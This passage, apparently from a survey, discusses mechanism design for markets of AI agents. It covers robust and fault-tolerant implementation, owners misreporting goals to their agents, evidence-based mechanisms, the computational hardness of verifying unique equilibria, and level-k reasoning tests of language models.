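If C's cost is really 5, joining is still dominant for A and B. C gains from joining only if both of them join, and since they will, "all join" remains the only equilibrium. If B's cost is also 5, A still joins regardless, but B and C each want to join only if the other does. "All join" is then still an equilibrium, but so is A joining alone. In that second equilibrium, the designer pays A 4.01 to join a service that has no other members and checks nothing.

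The designer can prevent this by insuring against the highest cost she thinks possible. If she promises 5.01 to a lone member and 2.01 each to a pair, joining is dominant for any agent with a cost of up to 5. She still pays nothing when all three join, and the reserve she must hold rises only from 4.01 to 5.01.

This remedy stops working as the highest possible cost approaches 6. If the designer insures agents against a cost of 5.9, an agent whose actual cost is 4 gets 1.91 when another member is missing and 2 when nobody is, so it has little reason to care whether the service is complete. An agent with a cost above 6 loses by joining even when everyone else joins. The designer would have to pay it even then, and every agent would have a reason to overstate its cost.

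### How a rare doubt spreads

An agent with a cost of 5 joins only if it thinks the chance that both others will join is about even or better. Its choice depends on what it believes about their costs and on what it thinks they believe about its own.

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) shows how badly a mechanism can fail when the designer does not know what the agents want. In its example, a planner pays two agents to investigate, at some cost to themselves, whether a defendant is guilty. Each agent gets a reward only if their reports match. If the reward is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both investigate and report the truth.

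Now suppose there is a 1% chance that agent 1 is a friend of the defendant and will report "innocent" whatever it finds. The possible circumstances are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before, and agent 1 is the defendant's friend only in circumstance 0. Agent 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Agent 1 can recognise 0, but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on.

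In circumstance 1, agent 2 puts a probability of 50.3% on circumstance 0. It therefore expects agent 1 to report "innocent" more often than not, and its best response is to do the same without investigating. An unbiased agent 1 that cannot tell circumstance 1 from circumstance 2 puts a probability of 50.3% on agent 2 being in that position, so it reports "innocent" too. The same reasoning extends to every circumstance. In the only equilibrium, both agents always report "innocent", although 99% of the time neither is biased.

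Pei and Strulovici stop the contagion by changing the payments. The planner acquits unless both agents report "guilty", and pays more for two matching "guilty" reports than for two matching "innocent" ones. An agent then makes a biased report only if it is considerably more than half sure that the other agent will make the same one, so the doubt stops spreading after a few steps. With an extra message to deal with unknown investigation costs, this design can approximately achieve any target rule, provided that one state is more likely than the others beforehand and the planner rarely misjudges the agents' preferences.

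But it guarantees only that some equilibrium achieves the target. Pei and Strulovici prove that if the agents have no stake in the verdict itself, every mechanism also has an equilibrium in which nobody investigates. That is discouraging for any service that pays AI agents to check facts they don't otherwise care about.

### An argument for full implementation

Contagion also explains why a designer who would accept one good equilibrium may still need full implementation. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, study a designer who asks only for partial implementation but wants it to survive small errors in her model of what the agents know and believe. They find that this requirement is closely tied to full implementation in *rationalizable* strategies, those that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that is never a best response. An earlier version (Oury and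 Tercieux, 2009) showed that if the agents know everything relevant about each other, the target rule must also satisfy Maskin's monotonicity.

If a bad strategy survives the deletion, some chain of beliefs supports it. The designer may then face agents whose beliefs differ only slightly from those she assumed, but for whom the bad strategy is best. The good equilibrium she was counting on does not extend to those agents. Oury (2015) showed that, when mechanisms have finitely many messages and the designer also has slight doubts about the payoffs, a rule passes the continuity test if and only if she can fully implement it in rationalizable strategies.

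The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a small error. Oury and Tercieux want the mechanism to work for every agent whose beliefs are close to those in the model. Pei and Strulovici want it to work with high probability, and this weaker requirement is why they can achieve any target rule with partial implementation. A platform that handles many unrelated trades might reasonably settle for high probability. That standard is less reassuring if one AI model acts for half the traders, because a mistake about that model would recur across many trades.

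### When an agent's value depends on what others know

A designer might prefer to assume nothing about the agents' beliefs. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) call a target rule *robustly implementable* if some mechanism gives the right outcome whatever the agents believe about one another, as long as they are rational and their rationality is common knowledge.

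If each agent's value depends only on its own information, this standard is no harder to meet than strict truthfulness. When honest reporting is strictly better than any lie whatever the others do, it is the only strategy left, so full implementation requires nothing more. The standard becomes harder to meet when an agent's value also depends on other agents' information. For example, an agent bidding for a used server could value it more accurately if it knew what the other bidders' agents had found out about the server's condition.

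Bergemann and Morris work through an example in which n agents share the benefit of a project and the designer chooses its size. Agent i has a private signal θᵢ between 0 and 1, and its value per unit of the project is

vᵢ = θᵢ + g × (sum of the other agents' signals)

where g is the weight of another agent's information relative to its own. The designer asks for the signals and sets payments that make honesty the best response to honesty. If the others do not report honestly, agent i's best report rᵢ is

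rᵢ = θᵢ + g × (sum of θⱼ − rⱼ over the other agents)

So agent i corrects for the others' lies. If g is 0.1 and each of the nine other agents understates its signal by 0.1, agent i should overstate its own by 0.09.

Suppose we know only that no agent's report is off by more than d. No agent then has a reason to be off by more than g(n − 1)d. Repeating the step k times leaves a possible error of at most (g(n − 1))ᵏ, which shrinks to zero only if g(n − 1) is below 1. The guarantee therefore requires

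g < 1/(n − 1)

The limit on the weight is 1/9 for ten agents and 1/99 for a hundred. The agents also need more rounds of reasoning as the weight approaches the limit. With ten agents, six rounds bring every report within 0.01 of the truth when the weight is 0.05, but it takes 44 rounds when the weight is 0.1.

Above the limit, no mechanism works. With eleven agents and a weight of 0.1, an agent with a signal of 0.8 might believe that the other ten all have 0.2, which makes its value 0.8 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 1. An agent with a signal of 0.2 might believe that the others all have 0.8, and its value is also 1. The two agents want the same things, so no system of rewards can make them behave differently. Honesty is still an equilibrium at any weight, but the designer can no longer be sure that the agents will play it.

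Large markets do not necessarily fail, because g may fall as the market grows. Bergemann and Morris derive this weight from the agents' information. Suppose an agent's value has a common part, the same for everyone, and a private part, specific to that agent, and the agent sees one noisy signal of the total. They give the formula for two agents. If the common part and the noise each have variance 1 and the private part has variance s, the same calculation for n agents gives g = 1/(1 + s(1 + s + n)).

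| Variance of private part | Agents | Weight g | Limit | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.111 | yes |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0097 | 0.0101 | yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.148 | 0.111 | no |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.010 | no |

In a large market, the guarantee holds roughly when the real differences between owners are at least as large as the errors in the agents' signals.

Building many agents on the same model and data could break this condition. If their owners give brief instructions and the model fills the gaps with the same assumptions, the private part of each agent's valuation shrinks. Common training data may also increase the common part's share. But each agent has read different listings and reviews, so what the others found is relevant to its own valuation. The effect is weaker if the agents also make the same errors, because each then learns less from the others'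 estimates.

When weights are unequal, Bergemann and Morris replace the simple limit with a requirement that all the eigenvalues of the table of weights be below 1. A hundred agents that each put a weight of 0.1 on only five others easily meet this requirement, because each agent's weights add up to 0.5. A designer could therefore restore the guarantee by splitting a market into small groups whose members' information matters little to other groups.

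### Agents without stable preferences

So far each agent has had a definite preference, even if the designer did not know it. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that standard truthful auctions fail when a language model's valuation depends on its prompt. Suppose an agent values a laptop at $300 when the listing calls it "refurbished" and at $250 when the listing calls it "used". Each bid is truthful because it matches what the agent would pay at that moment, but at most one can reflect the owner's interest. Guo proposes *obviously strategy-proof* auctions, where the worst result of following the truthful strategy is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. Such a simpler auction may well help an agent act on its current valuation, but it can't determine which wording produced the right valuation.

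Learning a model's preferences by watching it play takes many repetitions. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models against one another in five games. They needed about 150 repetitions of each match before the number of pairs of models they could reliably tell apart levelled off. Knowing how other models in the same family played did not help much either. In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 drove straight ahead in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. These models are fairly small, and the strongest models may be more consistent.

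If the designer can't predict some agents at all, she can try to make their behaviour irrelevant. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) assumes that up to k of the n participants are "faulty" and may do anything. They may be confused, malicious or pursuing something the designer has never thought of, and nobody knows who they are. Eliaz requires each ordinary participant's strategy to be best, and the outcome to remain one the designer wants, whatever the faulty participants do. The resulting equilibrium concept is the same as Nash equilibrium when k = 0, and when k = n − 1 it requires each strategy to be best whatever everyone else does.

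Eliaz proves that a designer can achieve this if the number of participants, n, is at least three, k is below n/2 − 1, and the target rule satisfies no veto power and a version of monotonicity adapted to k faults. The smallest group that can tolerate one faulty participant has five participants, while a group of ten can tolerate three and a group of a hundred can tolerate 48.

These numbers are generous, but they apply only when the ordinary participants know one another's preferences and the majority can settle the outcome without the rest, as when choosing among several suppliers. The checking service does not meet the second condition, because its target is that all three agents join. If a faulty agent stays out, the service misses that target no matter what the others are paid.

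The limit also applies to the total number of erratic agents, even if they all fail for the same reason. If 50 of 100 agents run on the same model and an update makes that model erratic, that single update puts the market over its limit of 48.

Gavan and Penta, in *Safe Implementation*, relax the requirement that the outcome stay exactly on target. The designer lists the outcomes she finds acceptable in each state, and the outcome must stay on that list after up to k deviations, including any caused by her misjudging someone's preferences. This restricts the punishments she can use. In one of their examples, a competition authority can stop three firms from colluding when demand is high only by threatening a measure that would bankrupt one of them. If the rules include that threat, a single deviation when demand is low could cause a bankruptcy that the authority considers unacceptable. It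 therefore has to drop the threat and accept less competition when demand is high.

Gavan and Penta find many economic settings in which safety requires little or no sacrifice. They also prove that when participants could have almost any preferences, even plausible safety requirements are impossible to meet, whatever theory of behaviour the designer uses. A designer who knows nothing about her AI agents is roughly in the second case.

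### Owners play first

The designer may be studying the wrong preferences. A target rule such as "sell to whoever values it most" normally concerns the preferences of the owners, who choose the agents and set their goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, warn that agents may also have private information and goals that differ from those of whoever delegates to them. Even if the agents are perfectly obedient, the owners must choose strategically which agents to use and what goals to give them before the mechanism starts.

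*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this earlier game for owners of learning agents. Each owner enters a few details, such as a production cost, and the agent learns through repeated play to do well given those details. An owner can often do better by entering false details than true ones.

In one example, two firms decide how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each has a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both tell their agents the truth, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If firm 1 instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, firm 2's agent cuts back to 1/8, and firm 1's true profit rises to 1/32. Firm 2 can do the same. In the equilibrium between the owners, both report a cost of 2/5, each agent produces 1/5, and each firm earns only 1/50. Customers benefit from the lower price, but a designer who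 had computed the equilibrium from the true costs would have predicted the wrong outcome.

Owners misreporting their preferences to their own agents is a serious problem for unique implementation, because it affects games in which iterated strict dominance leaves only one outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any such two-player game, if one player would do better by committing to a strategy before the other moves, that player's owner can gain by misreporting, provided that the agent accepts a wide enough range of inputs. This holds even when the agent has a dominant strategy. The false report works as a commitment because the agent keeps acting on it and the other agent adapts.

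The checking service passes this test. An owner gets 2 by committing its agent to joining and 0 by committing it to staying out, so the owner gains nothing from a false report.

The second-price auction does not guarantee a unique outcome. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by bidding something other than its true value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated repeated auctions between two learning agents, one told that the item was worth 1 and the other 0.5. The second agent lost each auction whatever it bid, so it had no reason to prefer a bid of 0.5 to a lower one, and its bids spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if both agents had bid truthfully.

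An owner who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival with a value of 0.5 always loses if it tells its agent the truth. If it enters a value of 1 instead, it always wins and gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then always goes to the owner who values it less, although each agent does its best with the value it was given. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners do best by telling their agents the truth.

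Owners also choose which agent to send, and the choice can matter a lot. In Mammadli and colleagues' version of the production game, average scores ranged from 8 to 49 out of 100 depending on the model. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as an earlier stage of the game. In their first example, two firms prepare for a negotiation. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23. A designer therefore can't rely on a unique equilibrium without checking what the owners will do before the agents meet.

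If the platform bans the tool, the firms still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second firm's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would presumably object.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built such a game from recorded negotiations between 13 language models. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the total payoff by about 11%, but only after they removed one outdated model from the list. With that model available, a second equilibrium existed in which both sides chose it and did worse than with no restriction. The analysis treats average scores as exact payoffs, but Mammadli and colleagues found such matches to be noisy, so the particular equilibria may not be reliable. The example still shows that a designer can lose her guarantee by overlooking one option.

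Another candidate for the real player is the model itself. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers a population in which many people follow the advice of a few language models, each choosing for the benefit of all its users. It proves that if each model serves only one side of a market, the possible outcomes are exactly the ordinary equilibria. This changes if a model serves both sides. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player acting alone always defects. But suppose one model advises 60% of the people on each side and pairs form at random. If everyone else defects, its users average 1.8 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If everyone else cooperates, its users average 3 by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting. The model therefore does better by telling all its users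 to cooperate, even though those who meet a defector get 0 instead of 1.

Looking at owners has a practical advantage for the designer because economists have methods for estimating a firm's costs and profits, whereas a model's preferences may depend on the prompt. But she then has to analyse two games, and a guarantee about the second is worth little without one about the first.

### Using evidence instead of preferences

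Most of the mechanisms above distinguish one state from another by exploiting a change in somebody's preferences, so they can't distinguish states in which everyone's preferences are the same. For example, a plaintiff wants higher damages and a defendant wants lower ones whatever the true harm was, so only a rule that always awards the same amount satisfies Maskin's monotonicity.

*Implementation with Evidence*, by Kartik and Tercieux, shows that a designer can implement rules that fail monotonicity if participants can back up their claims with evidence. In some settings, a small preference for honesty is enough to make any target rule eligible for implementation. Developers try to train this preference into AI models, but how far it holds varies by model.

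*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) comes closest to a mechanism that ignores preferences. The designer knows only a cap on how much the choice of outcome can matter to any agent, and how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. The agents know the state, but not what evidence the others hold.

In one example, a court must award low, medium or high damages. The plaintiff may hold a document that rules out low damages. She has it with probability 0.6 if the true damages are medium and 0.4 if they are high. A plaintiff with medium damages can hide the document one time in three, so that she produces it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as if the damages were high. Banerjee and Chen call this strategy a *perfect deception*, and prove that if one is possible and no evidence could refute it, no mechanism can separate the two states regardless of preferences.

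Now suppose that a plaintiff with high damages has a small chance of also holding a second document, which exists only when damages are high. A plaintiff with medium damages can never produce it, so she can't imitate the pattern perfectly. Even this small chance is enough for the court to reach the right award in every equilibrium.

The mechanism lets one agent bet against another's claim. Banerjee and Chen illustrate this with a deck of cards that is secretly missing a black card. A bet that wins $0.99 on red and loses $1 on black loses half a cent on average with a full deck, but gains about 1.5 cents with the incomplete one. Only someone who knows that the claim is false wants to take the bet. In equilibrium nobody pays anything, and the payments promised off the equilibrium path are at most roughly equal to what is at stake in the outcome. The mechanism works with two or more agents,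 and meets its target if and only if no perfect deception exists.

Banerjee and Chen say that they do not intend their mechanism as a practical procedure. The agents still have to care about money in a predictable way, so it offers little help with an agent whose behaviour changes with the wording of the rules. The designer no longer has to know what the agents want, but she now has to know how often each kind of evidence turns up in each state. The agents' logs may make these frequencies easier to learn than the agents' preferences, but the result would fail if evidence could be forged. If a plaintiff with medium damages could fake the second document, the perfect deception would be possible again.

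## How hard is it to compute or verify that an equilibrium is unique?

The checking service has three agents with two choices each, so a designer can look for bad equilibria by hand. Real markets are much larger. Even if a designer knows exactly what every agent wants, she has to verify that her rules allow only one equilibrium, and the agents have to find it.

Verifying that an equilibrium is unique is hard in general, even with two agents. Finding an equilibrium is also hard, but the designer can often spare the agents that work by telling them the equilibrium. Both tasks become much easier if she builds the game and the proof of uniqueness together.

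### Looking for a second equilibrium

A computer can search a small game completely for equilibria. If two players have 10 strategies each, there are about a million ways to choose which strategies each player uses, and the computer can test every one. With 40 strategies each, there are about 10²⁴. Better methods skip most of these cases, but no known method is fast on every game.

Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here "fast" means *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but this question, known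 as P versus NP, is still open.

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives a simpler proof that turns a logic formula into a game. The formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. In the game, each of the two players can name a setting, such as "x is true", challenge a variable or a clause, or stay out. The table gives a player's payoff.

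| Player's choice | Other player names a setting | Other player challenges | Other player stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a setting | 1, or −2 if the two settings contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Challenge a variable | 2, or 2 − n if the setting is for that variable | −2 | −2 |
| Challenge a clause | 2, or 2 − n if the setting satisfies that clause | −2 | −2 |
| Stay out | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players staying out is always an equilibrium, because a player who does anything else while the other stays out gets −2. Now suppose some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and each player picks one of its n settings uniformly at random. Each then gets 1. A player who instead challenges a variable gets 2 − n with probability 1/n and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. Staying out also yields 1, and challenging a clause yields at most 1 on average because at least one of the settings satisfies it.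 Neither player gains by deviating, so the game has a second equilibrium.

If the assignment violates a clause, challenging that clause always yields 2, so the pattern is not an equilibrium. The other payoffs rule out the other candidate equilibria, because challenging a variable is profitable if the other player names it too rarely, and players who risk contradicting each other do better by staying out.

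The three clauses "x is true or y is true", "x is false or y is true" and "x is true or y is false" all hold only if x and y are both true, so the game built from them has two equilibria. Adding "x is false or y is false" leaves staying out as the only equilibrium. A designer who could quickly tell such games apart could quickly solve any logic problem of this kind. The games need not be enormous. A formula with 200 variables and 850 clauses gives each player 1,451 strategies, but it has about 10⁶⁰ possible assignments.

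This also makes uniqueness harder to prove than non-uniqueness. Once someone finds a second equilibrium, others can check it quickly. If every game with a unique equilibrium had a similarly short proof of uniqueness, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most computer scientists doubt.

Weaker guarantees are also hard to check. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular action, such as cheating, occurs in at least one equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) shows that uniqueness remains hard to decide even when the players are interchangeable and every payoff is 0 or 1.

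A designer might accept several equilibria if they were nearly the same. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which two players with identical interests face a single opponent. It considers approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε shrinks as the number of strategies grows. Distinguishing a game whose approximate equilibria are all close together from one that has two far apart is NP-hard, even if any answer is allowed for games in between.

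They also construct such a game, with two actions per player and payoffs in simple fractions, whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. One player takes its second action with probability (9√3 − 11)/600, or about 0.0076, so the equilibrium cannot be written exactly using fractions of whole numbers.

With two players and a fixed ε, the search is easier. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, point out that an existing method can search in *quasi-polynomial* time for two approximate equilibria that are far apart. This means roughly n^(log n) steps for n strategies, which is much less than exponential time for large n. But 1,000 strategies still require about 10³⁰ steps, and a smaller ε requires more.

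### Finding the first equilibrium

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, so the agents face a search problem instead of a yes-or-no question. Computer scientists measure its difficulty with a class called *PPAD*. Problems in this class are like finding the end of a path through a huge set of numbered rooms joined by one-way corridors, with at most one corridor into each room and one out. The path starts in a room that has only an exit. It must end somewhere, because the number of rooms is finite and the path can't loop back on itself. A short program can compute which rooms come before and after any given room, but the path may be extremely long. If the room numbers have 100 binary digits and the path visits most of the rooms, following it at a billion rooms a second would take about 40 trillion years.

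PPAD contains the problems that a computer can quickly translate into finding an end of such a path. Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any of them. The best evidence that PPAD is hard is that nobody has found a fast general method for solving its problems, but cryptography also provides some. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a proof from 2022 that such a method would break at least one of two standard cryptographic assumptions.

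Approximate equilibria are not much easier to find. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best fast method for two players can still leave a player able to gain about 0.31 by deviating. They prove that with enough players, no fast method can guarantee to keep this possible gain to 0.99 or less, under a hypothesis about PPAD discussed below. This remains true if only 1% of the players have to meet that limit. In *The computational intractability of not worst-responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) similarly find that equilibria without randomisation are no easier to find if players only have to avoid their worst responses.

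If agents don't know the payoffs and can learn them only by asking about one combination of actions at a time, the number of questions they need grows exponentially with the number of players, as Rubinstein (2016) shows in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to predict what agents will do in a market that nobody designed. They matter less for a designed mechanism, because the designer can publish the intended equilibrium. Each agent can then easily check it by comparing its recommended strategy with its alternatives, assuming that the others follow their recommendations. But the agents must still believe that the others will do so.

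### Deletion is easy to check if it is strict

Iterated strict dominance avoids much of this difficulty. To test a strategy, a computer looks for another strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, that does better against everything the other agents might still play. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. If three agents have 100 strategies each, every round deletes at least one of the 300 strategies, so the process takes at most 45,150 tests. Apt notes in *Order Independence and Rationalizability* that the order of deletion makes no difference in a finite game. The designer and the agents will therefore reach the same result if they run the procedure separately.

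The list of deletions is then a short proof of uniqueness, but only some games have such a list. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly, but neither strategy is dominated, so nothing can be deleted.

*Weak dominance* is less reliable. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In the game below, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is B's.

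| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A plays Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for B, and A ends with 2. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and A ends with 1. Two agents that reason carefully but start with different deletions can therefore expect different outcomes. Deciding whether some order of deletion leaves a single combination is NP-complete.

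This is why the bonuses in the checking service had to be slightly above 4 and 1: the extra cent makes each deletion strict.

### Short programs, huge games

A method that is fast relative to the size of the payoff table may still be useless if the table is too large to write down. Protocols for AI agents are usually programs, and a short program can define an enormous game. Suppose two agents each answer yes or no to 30 questions. Each has about a billion possible sets of answers, so the table has about 10¹⁸ cells. Reading the table once at a billion cells a second would take more than 36 years.

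The number of strategies grows even faster when agents can respond to what they observe. An agent that might receive any of 10 messages, and has four possible replies to each, has 4¹⁰ strategies, or about a million. With 20 messages it has about a trillion. In a game written out in full, a computer can quickly check whether there is an equilibrium without randomisation by testing every cell. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the same question becomes NP-hard when players have private information that affects their choices. For Markov games, in which play moves between states, they show that it is *PSPACE-hard*, or at least as hard as any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. That class of problems includes all of NP and is probably larger.

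### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Some estimates of how hard these problems are relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have at most three parts. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

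The new algorithms hardly affect what anyone can compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For Anthropic's approach, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds no gain on general formulas below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

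The refutation also does not affect NP-hardness, because the new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. Relative to other problems in NP, deciding whether an equilibrium is unique is as hard as it was before.

It does remove the support for some more precise estimates of running time. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used ETH in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes roughly quasi-polynomial time. Deligkas and colleagues extended this to several other questions, including whether a two-player game has two approximate equilibria that are far apart. Nobody has found faster algorithms for these problems, but the argument that none exist relied on ETH, which is now known to be false.

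A slightly weaker argument may replace it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which only rules out algorithms whose running time has an exponent of n^(1−δ) for some fixed δ above zero. The new algorithms save much less than that, so they don't contradict it. The paper proves that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. It doesn't discuss equilibria, but its result seems to apply to them. The earlier proofs turn a formula of size s into a game with roughly 2^√s strategies, so the result would still exclude a running time of n^((log n)^0.99), just short of the old bound. Separately, *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) links finding a nearly best equilibrium to finding a small hidden group of mutually connected points in a random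 network, and that link never depended on ETH.

The results of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues on finding any approximate equilibrium use a separate hypothesis, often called "ETH for PPAD", that finding the end of the path takes nearly exponential time. If ETH is false, then so is the strictest version of this hypothesis, which allows no savings in the exponent, because a computer can write the search for the end of the path as a logic formula of about the same size. But Deng and colleagues point out that the original hypothesis already allows savings as small as those the new algorithms achieve. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states Rubinstein's result in a form that only a much larger saving would undermine, and *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy* (2015) shows that an even weaker assumption would still give a quasi-polynomial bound.

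AI has also strengthened the case that equilibria are hard to find. Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI has proved "PCP for PPAD", a conjecture proposed in the 2015 paper. One consequence is that it is PPAD-hard to find an outcome in which almost every agent is almost content with its choice, even in networks where each agent has two actions and deals with only three others.

### Building the game with its proof

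These hardness results all concern methods that must work on every game. A designer only needs to understand the game she builds, and she can choose rules that make a proof of uniqueness simple.

Suppose 100 agents can join the checking service on the same terms as before. There are about 10³⁰ combinations of choices, but an agent's payoff depends only on how many others join. The earlier promises to a lone member and to a pair therefore still make joining dominant for everyone, and the designer can prove this without examining most of the combinations. Similarly, in an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism with 50 parts and two choices in each, an agent has about 10¹⁵ plans, but the proof repeats one deletion step 50 times.

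Long proofs are less of an obstacle than they used to be, because AI can write them and software can check them. *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, describes one proof with 475 files of Lean code. A proof about a mechanism with many rules and special cases might be tedious, but it should rarely need to be that long.

Someone still has to read the statement that the computer checked. Szeider examined the Lean version of OpenAI's result and found that it stated the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. A gap like that could matter more in a mechanism. A correct proof that everyone joins the service, assuming a joining cost of 4, gives no assurance if B's cost is really 4.5 or if the platform's software pays the bonuses late.

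Proving that two mechanisms each have a unique equilibrium doesn't automatically prove that they have one when combined. Suppose agents A and B each choose a data format on separate platforms. Each gets 1 from the new format and 0.5 from the old one, so choosing the new format is dominant. Then the platforms start exchanging data, and each agent gets an extra 2 if the formats match. Now both agents choosing the old format is also an equilibrium, because each gets 2.5 and would get only 1 by switching alone.

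| A's format, B's format | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| new, new | 3 | 3 |
| new, old | 1 | 0.5 |
| old, new | 0.5 | 1 |
| old, old | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Now it is also an equilibrium for both agents to keep the old format. Both original proofs are still correct, but they apply to games the agents no longer play. An owner who gives an agent a new tool or a side payment can cause the same problem, so the designer has to limit such connections or include them in her proof.

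A regulator who receives someone else's mechanism is in a weaker position than its designer. A dishonest platform could choose a secret assignment, write a long formula that the assignment satisfies, and build a game from the formula as Conitzer and Sandholm do. The game would then have a second equilibrium that only agents that knew the assignment could easily find. The regulator might search for it without success, but she can instead require the platform to supply a machine-checkable proof of uniqueness and reject any mechanism without one. She would then also reject some sound mechanisms whose designers could not find a proof.

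## Do AI agents play the strategies that mechanisms make optimal?

A proof that a mechanism has only one equilibrium helps a designer only if the agents play that equilibrium. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiment, students faced a game in which only one outcome survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and most of them played something else. AI agents might do better because they can work through long calculations without losing patience, or worse if they give a familiar answer to a game whose rules have changed.

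Mechanisms differ in how much they require of an agent. In a second-price auction, an agent only has to see that one bid is best whatever the others do. In an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, it has to follow a long chain of reasoning about the others and trust them to do the same. Recent models usually recognise a dominant strategy, but they are less reliable when the best choice depends on how far the others reason.

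### Counting steps of reasoning

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) measures depth of reasoning with games built so that each depth leads to a different choice. In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player gets 24 more for naming exactly two less than the other player, or 8 more for naming exactly one less. A level-0 player ignores its opponent and names 70, the highest number. A level-1 player names 68, the best reply to 70, which earns 68 + 24 = 92. A level-2 player names 66, the best reply to 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

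The other games were an all-pay auction (losers also pay their bids), a demand game (two players each claim part of a total of 20), and a ring of five players. In the ring, the best reply is sometimes 3 lower and sometimes 7 higher than the neighbours' number, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same amount repeatedly.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at levels 1 to 10. They either described the opponent's level to the model or let it look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random noise. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right choice. Where they looked up past choices, it uses the least noisy version.

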